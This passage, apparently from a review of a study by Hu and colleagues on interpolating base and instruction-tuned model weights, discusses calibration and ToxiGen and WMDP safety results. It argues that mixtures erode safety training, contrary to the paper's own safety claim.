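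Hu and colleagues don't measure sharpness or the loss along the path, so this explanation remains a conjecture. A sharp minimum may not explain the jump near α = 1, because a step past the tuned model should also leave the minimum, and Gemma's calibration error rose slightly after that step. Performance collapsed further out, with accuracy on MATH down to 0.6% at α = 2. The explanation also doesn't show why a mixture should be more accurate than both endpoints, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge having no formal theory of this.

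### Safety

Moving towards the base model can undo safety training. Hu and colleagues tested this with two benchmarks, ToxiGen for toxic language and WMDP for hazardous knowledge. Higher scores are safer on ToxiGen, while lower scores are safer on WMDP.

| Model | α | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| | 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| | 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| | 1 (tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 |
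| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 (base) | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| | 0.5 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| | 0.9 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| | 1 (tuned) | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Mixing in 10% of the base weights lowered Gemma's ToxiGen score by 28 points and Qwen's by 25, and Qwen's drop was larger than its entire gain from tuning. The drop occurs at the same mixture as the jump in ECE, so uneven testing could have exaggerated it too. If the drop is real, even the light mixture that looked attractive for Gemma-3-27B could substantially lower its ToxiGen score, but ToxiGen results for that model are missing.

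In Hu and colleagues' own table, every interpolated Qwen model scored worse than the base model on ToxiGen, and every interpolated Gemma model scored worse than both endpoints on WMDP. The margins were small, but these results contradict their argument that any mixture is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone", which is already public. The argument also overlooks that a mixture could be more helpful than the base model to someone with harmful aims, if it follows instructions better but has lost much of the tuned model's caution. Neither benchmark tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, which would be the first thing to check before releasing a mixture.
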